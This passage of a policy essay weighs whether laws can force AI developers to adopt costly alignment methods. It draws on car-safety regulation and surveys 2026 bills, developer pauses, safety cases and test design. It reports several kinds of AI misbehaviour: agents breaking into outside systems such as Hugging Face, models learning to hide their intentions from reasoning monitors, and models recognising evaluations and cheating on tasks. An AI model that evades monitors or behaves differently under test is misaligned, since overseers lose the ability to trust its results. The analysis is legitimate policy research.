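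The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 had a similar clause, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Brookings, the maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the clause and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

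Each clause set a minimum that a developer could not lower by rewriting its own framework, though neither prescribed an alignment method. In both states, the legislature voted for that minimum, but the governor kept it out of the law. So the first premise is more accurate about what governors will sign than about what legislatures will pass.

### Forced technology and the politics of 2026

NHTSA's early attempts to force technology mostly failed, but Congress succeeded in forcing cleaner exhaust. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required model year 1975 cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. Manufacturers objected that they could not meet the limits, which did not take full effect until the early 1980s. But most model year 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which were almost unknown on earlier ones. A converter costs the buyer money and cleans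 air that mostly other people breathe, so converters would probably not have spread through consumer demand alone.

Costly alignment methods divide costs and benefits in much the same way. The 1970 law had a large advantage, though, because laboratories can measure tailpipe emissions. Congress could set a limit and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. Nobody can yet measure alignment as reliably.

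In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into systems outside their developers' control, most prominently at Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills that members of Congress proposed in response. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes a Senate draft. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

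| Proposal | Main duty | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Audits and assessments that depend on the company's size | The commerce secretary, if the company's actions pose an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems | The developer itself |
| Senate draft | Prove reasonable precautions if asked; admit government auditors | Under negotiation, possibly with a role for federal courts |
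| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish the findings, admit registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Sanders and Casar's planned bill | Never develop or deploy superintelligence | The ban would apply from the start |

None of these proposals names an alignment method, but a power to block models could still force developers to use one if they expected officials to block a model without it. Officials would rarely block a model under Anthropic's draft, because the risk has to be imminent and as severe as the catastrophic risks in the state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading developers had disclosed reached that level. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

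At the federal level too, the main obstacle is the executive. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax and suggested that existing powers are enough. But his administration's export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on June 12, and it restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government can evidently impose large costs on a developer when it sees a threat to national security, though it has not yet treated poor alignment as such a threat.

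OpenAI's position has changed more than the president's. In June it proposed a federal framework in which a government body would evaluate the most capable models but not approve or block them (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). By September it wanted mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that because of the recent jump in capabilities, the company now supports some California bills it had earlier declined to endorse. Lehane hopes states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can then codify.

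### Methods that also improve the product

Some alignment methods spread without a law because customers want the result. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training. The method lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary training. Backup cameras spread for a similar reason, because drivers like them for parking, even though they mainly protect people outside the car.

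Other methods offer customers less. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of misbehavior. If the developer also rewards the model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer that follows this advice gives up information that might have improved the model's performance, and its customers will not notice any benefit.

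OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly argues that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. This protects companies like Hugging Face from a model that is still learning. The model may also get less practice using the web, a skill customers do want.

An accident can change who benefits from a safety method. Before July 2026, the damage from an escaping model seemed likely to fall on people other than the developer. Since then OpenAI has faced investigations and a lawsuit from California, so better containment also protects the developer. Liability of this kind makes some costly methods worth adopting, but only against harms that a court can trace to one company.

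### Pauses, delays and embedded evaluators

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). In November it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

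Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next generation. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

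Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, Anthropic gave up nearly half of it.

OpenAI's pauses followed serious incidents, so they mainly show that a developer will accept costs once it is in trouble. Anthropic's delay is better evidence against the second premise. Amodei insisted that no incident or suspected incident had caused it, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). But outsiders can't check this or know whether training would have started in November. Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors at least did not punish the company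 for the delay.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as a commitment the company made alone. The news agency ANI reported in September that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match it. Hosting evaluators takes little computing power, but the company risks leaks and loses some control over what the public learns.

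Anthropic's new waiting period is the best evidence of how much disadvantage a developer will accept on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research aimed at improving future models. The wait is meant to keep people involved as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company has a three-month lead, the required wait could last as long as the entire lead.

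So developers do accept sacrifices, but smaller ones than they say are needed. This also weakens the inference from the premises to the conclusion. A company that would lose its lead by waiting 90 days alone may be willing to wait if its rivals have to wait too. Leading developers may therefore have reason to ask for rules that go beyond their own practice, and two of them asked for such rules in late 2026.

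Their requests deserve some suspicion. Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws, while Amodei's November essay asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed. The company may have changed its mind, or it may ask for more regulation in essays than in the bills it drafts. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts and members of Congress think the proposals would not stop the most dangerous developments.

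### What a requirement could specify

A law could require a specific method, such as the 60- to 90-day wait or training without live internet access. Inspectors could check compliance from computer logs, and an embedded evaluator would probably notice a blatant breach. But developers could exploit the definitions. If the wait begins when training ends, a company could keep training the model a little and never declare it finished. It could also do the research with a slightly earlier version that it doesn't count as advancing the frontier.

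A method named in law may also go out of date, as the federal headlight standard did, and alignment research moves much faster than headlight design. Naming methods makes most sense for practices that should stay useful whatever the next models look like, such as storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, as OpenAI advises.

Alternatively, the law could require a measured result, as NHTSA's standards do. A regulator might give a model 10,000 tasks in which cheating is possible and require that it cheat in fewer than ten. This lets developers choose the method and is easy to enforce, provided the model behaves the same way outside the test.

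A product that passes a regulator's test may behave differently in use. In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

AI models may do something similar without anyone having programmed it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A good test score is weaker evidence of good behavior in use when a model can recognize the test, although recognizing it does not prove that the model behaves better during it.

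OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognize tests and setting a level at which training must stop. That helps only if the developer can detect when a model recognizes a test, and the model's output may not show it. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real work, which requires access to the developer's records and raises privacy problems.

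A result-based rule could also tie safeguards to capability. Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of several successive capability thresholds. It wants the first threshold to depend on how well developers can monitor their models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

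To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

- N is the number of pieces, usually words or parts of words, into which the model divides the text.
- pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all N pieces.

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity also depends on the text and on how the model divides it, since longer pieces are harder to predict. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step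 reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model more capable in other ways. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

A spending requirement would avoid these measurement problems, but the law would have to define what counts as alignment. It might require large developers to devote a tenth of their computing power to alignment, and accountants could verify the total. Training on human feedback is alignment work, but a company would pay for it anyway to improve its product, and could relabel enough of it to reach 10 percent without doing anything new. Even a voluntary promise of this kind proved hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar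 with the work, that the team never received it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators must persuade the regulator to accept their safety case before starting work.

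In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI proposed something similar for AI, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

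Its guidelines are fairly concrete about what a developer should do:

- clean the training tasks so that they don't reward cheating;
- attack its own containment with partly trained versions of the model, and close the gaps they find;
- monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time;
- keep track of where it has used a misaligned model to produce data or grade other models, so that it can undo the effects.

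Under OpenAI's proposed training safety guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of managers responsible for training. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still release the model carelessly.

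A safety case can adapt to new models better than a named method can, and it depends less on any single test because it combines many pieces of evidence. Its weakness is that the developer who writes it wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

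The managers who can veto a training run at OpenAI all work for the company, which wants to finish the run. A law that only required developers to write safety cases would share the main weakness of SB 53, because each developer would decide what counts as a good argument. The British offshore model would do more, because the regulator has to accept the safety case. It would also be slower and much more expensive. If a review took a month and a developer began four large runs a year, the developer could spend a third of the year waiting, unless it trained one model while the regulator reviewed another. The regulator would also need staff who understand frontier training well enough to find flaws in a safety case, and AI companies pay such people very well.

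OpenAI has since partly acted on its own proposal. By November 18 it had introduced safety cases internally, required a safety review between stages of development, and acknowledged that this slowed its releases. Four days later Pachocki called for shared measures of progress and agreement on how much monitoring should improve before each threshold. The company's November 30 proposal took up these ideas but left open how to enforce the thresholds and what governments would do.

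No American state requires a safety case before training. If one did now, OpenAI would spend little extra on the documents because it already writes them. A requirement that an outsider accept them would still be new, and OpenAI has not clearly called for one in its proposals.

### A rule that needs evidence from use

A rule requiring costly alignment methods could face the same problem as the truck brake rule in *PACCAR*, which needed evidence from use even though use of the brakes depended on the rule. Nobody knows how well a method works on a frontier model until a developer tries it on one, and developers with rivals close behind have little reason to try.

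The benefit of a mandate may be harder to show for AI than for cars. NHTSA could estimate the benefit of stability control from thousands of fatal crashes a year. The disasters that alignment methods should prevent have not happened, so a regulator can't count them or show that a method has made them rarer. Near misses such as the Hugging Face attack are the best substitute, so incident reports are valuable as evidence for regulators as well as for their direct effect on safety.

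The need to prove that a method works before requiring it mainly constrains agencies whose rules a court will test against a statute. Congress or a state legislature can require a method without that proof, as Congress did with exhaust limits in 1970. But if the legislature leaves the details to an agency and requires it to show that the rule is practicable, the agency faces the same problem.

A government could fund a public trial that trains two versions of a medium-sized model, one with the method and one without, and publish the differences in behavior, capability and cost. The trial would be far cheaper than training a frontier model and would take months, rather than the two decades needed for truck brakes. The result might not hold for larger models, so the government would have to repeat the trial as capabilities grew.

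Foreign adoption could also supply the evidence, as the use of antilock brakes on European trucks did. The European Code already requires signatories to justify to the AI Office the release of each model. If the office came to expect safety cases for training as well, American developers selling in Europe would have to write them. An American law requiring safety cases for training would then codify what American companies already did.

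The quickest way to get evidence is for a leading developer to adopt a method before others do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives an example from hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He is describing his own company's influence, so his confidence should be discounted somewhat. But Anthropic also calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and legislators could use the results if the company publishes how much the wait slowed its research. If it keeps them private, only Anthropic will know how much a 60-day rule would burden developers.

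### Few developers and short-lived models

California's law covers only five to eight companies, so each company that voluntarily adopts a method raises uptake sharply. If five companies lead the industry, the first to adopt a method raises uptake from zero to 20 percent. NHTSA required stability control when uptake was at 71 percent, and a legislature that waited for that level would have to wait until four of the five companies had adopted the method.

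Once one leading developer has adopted a practice, such as embedded evaluators or safety cases, a law could require it of the others. Such a law would codify what the first company already does, but for its rivals it would be close to a technology-forcing mandate. The pessimistic argument doesn't cover this case because it treats the leading developers as a group. The first company may prefer methods that suit its own models or burden its competitors, so legislators would need independent advice on whether the method is worth requiring.

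The small number of firms also has a drawback, because almost everyone who knows what a method costs at the frontier works for a company that the rule would bind. NHTSA likewise depended on manufacturers for information about their plans, but it could at least buy a car and test it.

Replacing the American car fleet takes about two decades, but AI developers replace their leading models within months and can change or withdraw older ones that run on their own servers. A new requirement could therefore reach most AI use within a year or so. The exception is models with published weights, because anyone may keep a copy.

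At this speed, a rule that took NHTSA's typical five years would arrive after many generations of models, and any method it named might no longer be in use. That favors laws in which Congress sets the goal and an agency can quickly update the tests, although courts and presidents have often slowed agencies with that kind of power.

Cars and AI models also differ in what partial compliance achieves. If 95 percent of new cars have stability control, the public gets roughly 95 percent of the benefit. If the main danger from AI is a catastrophe that a single model could cause, one careless developer may undo much of the benefit of the others' precautions. A mandate that changes only one company's behavior could be very valuable, but any company it fails to reach, including those in China, could still cause the catastrophe. Amodei proposes combining American rules with tighter controls on exports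 of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American developers have time to be careful. President Trump cites competition with China to argue for lighter rules. How much delay Congress will impose on American companies probably depends on how far ahead of China it believes they are.
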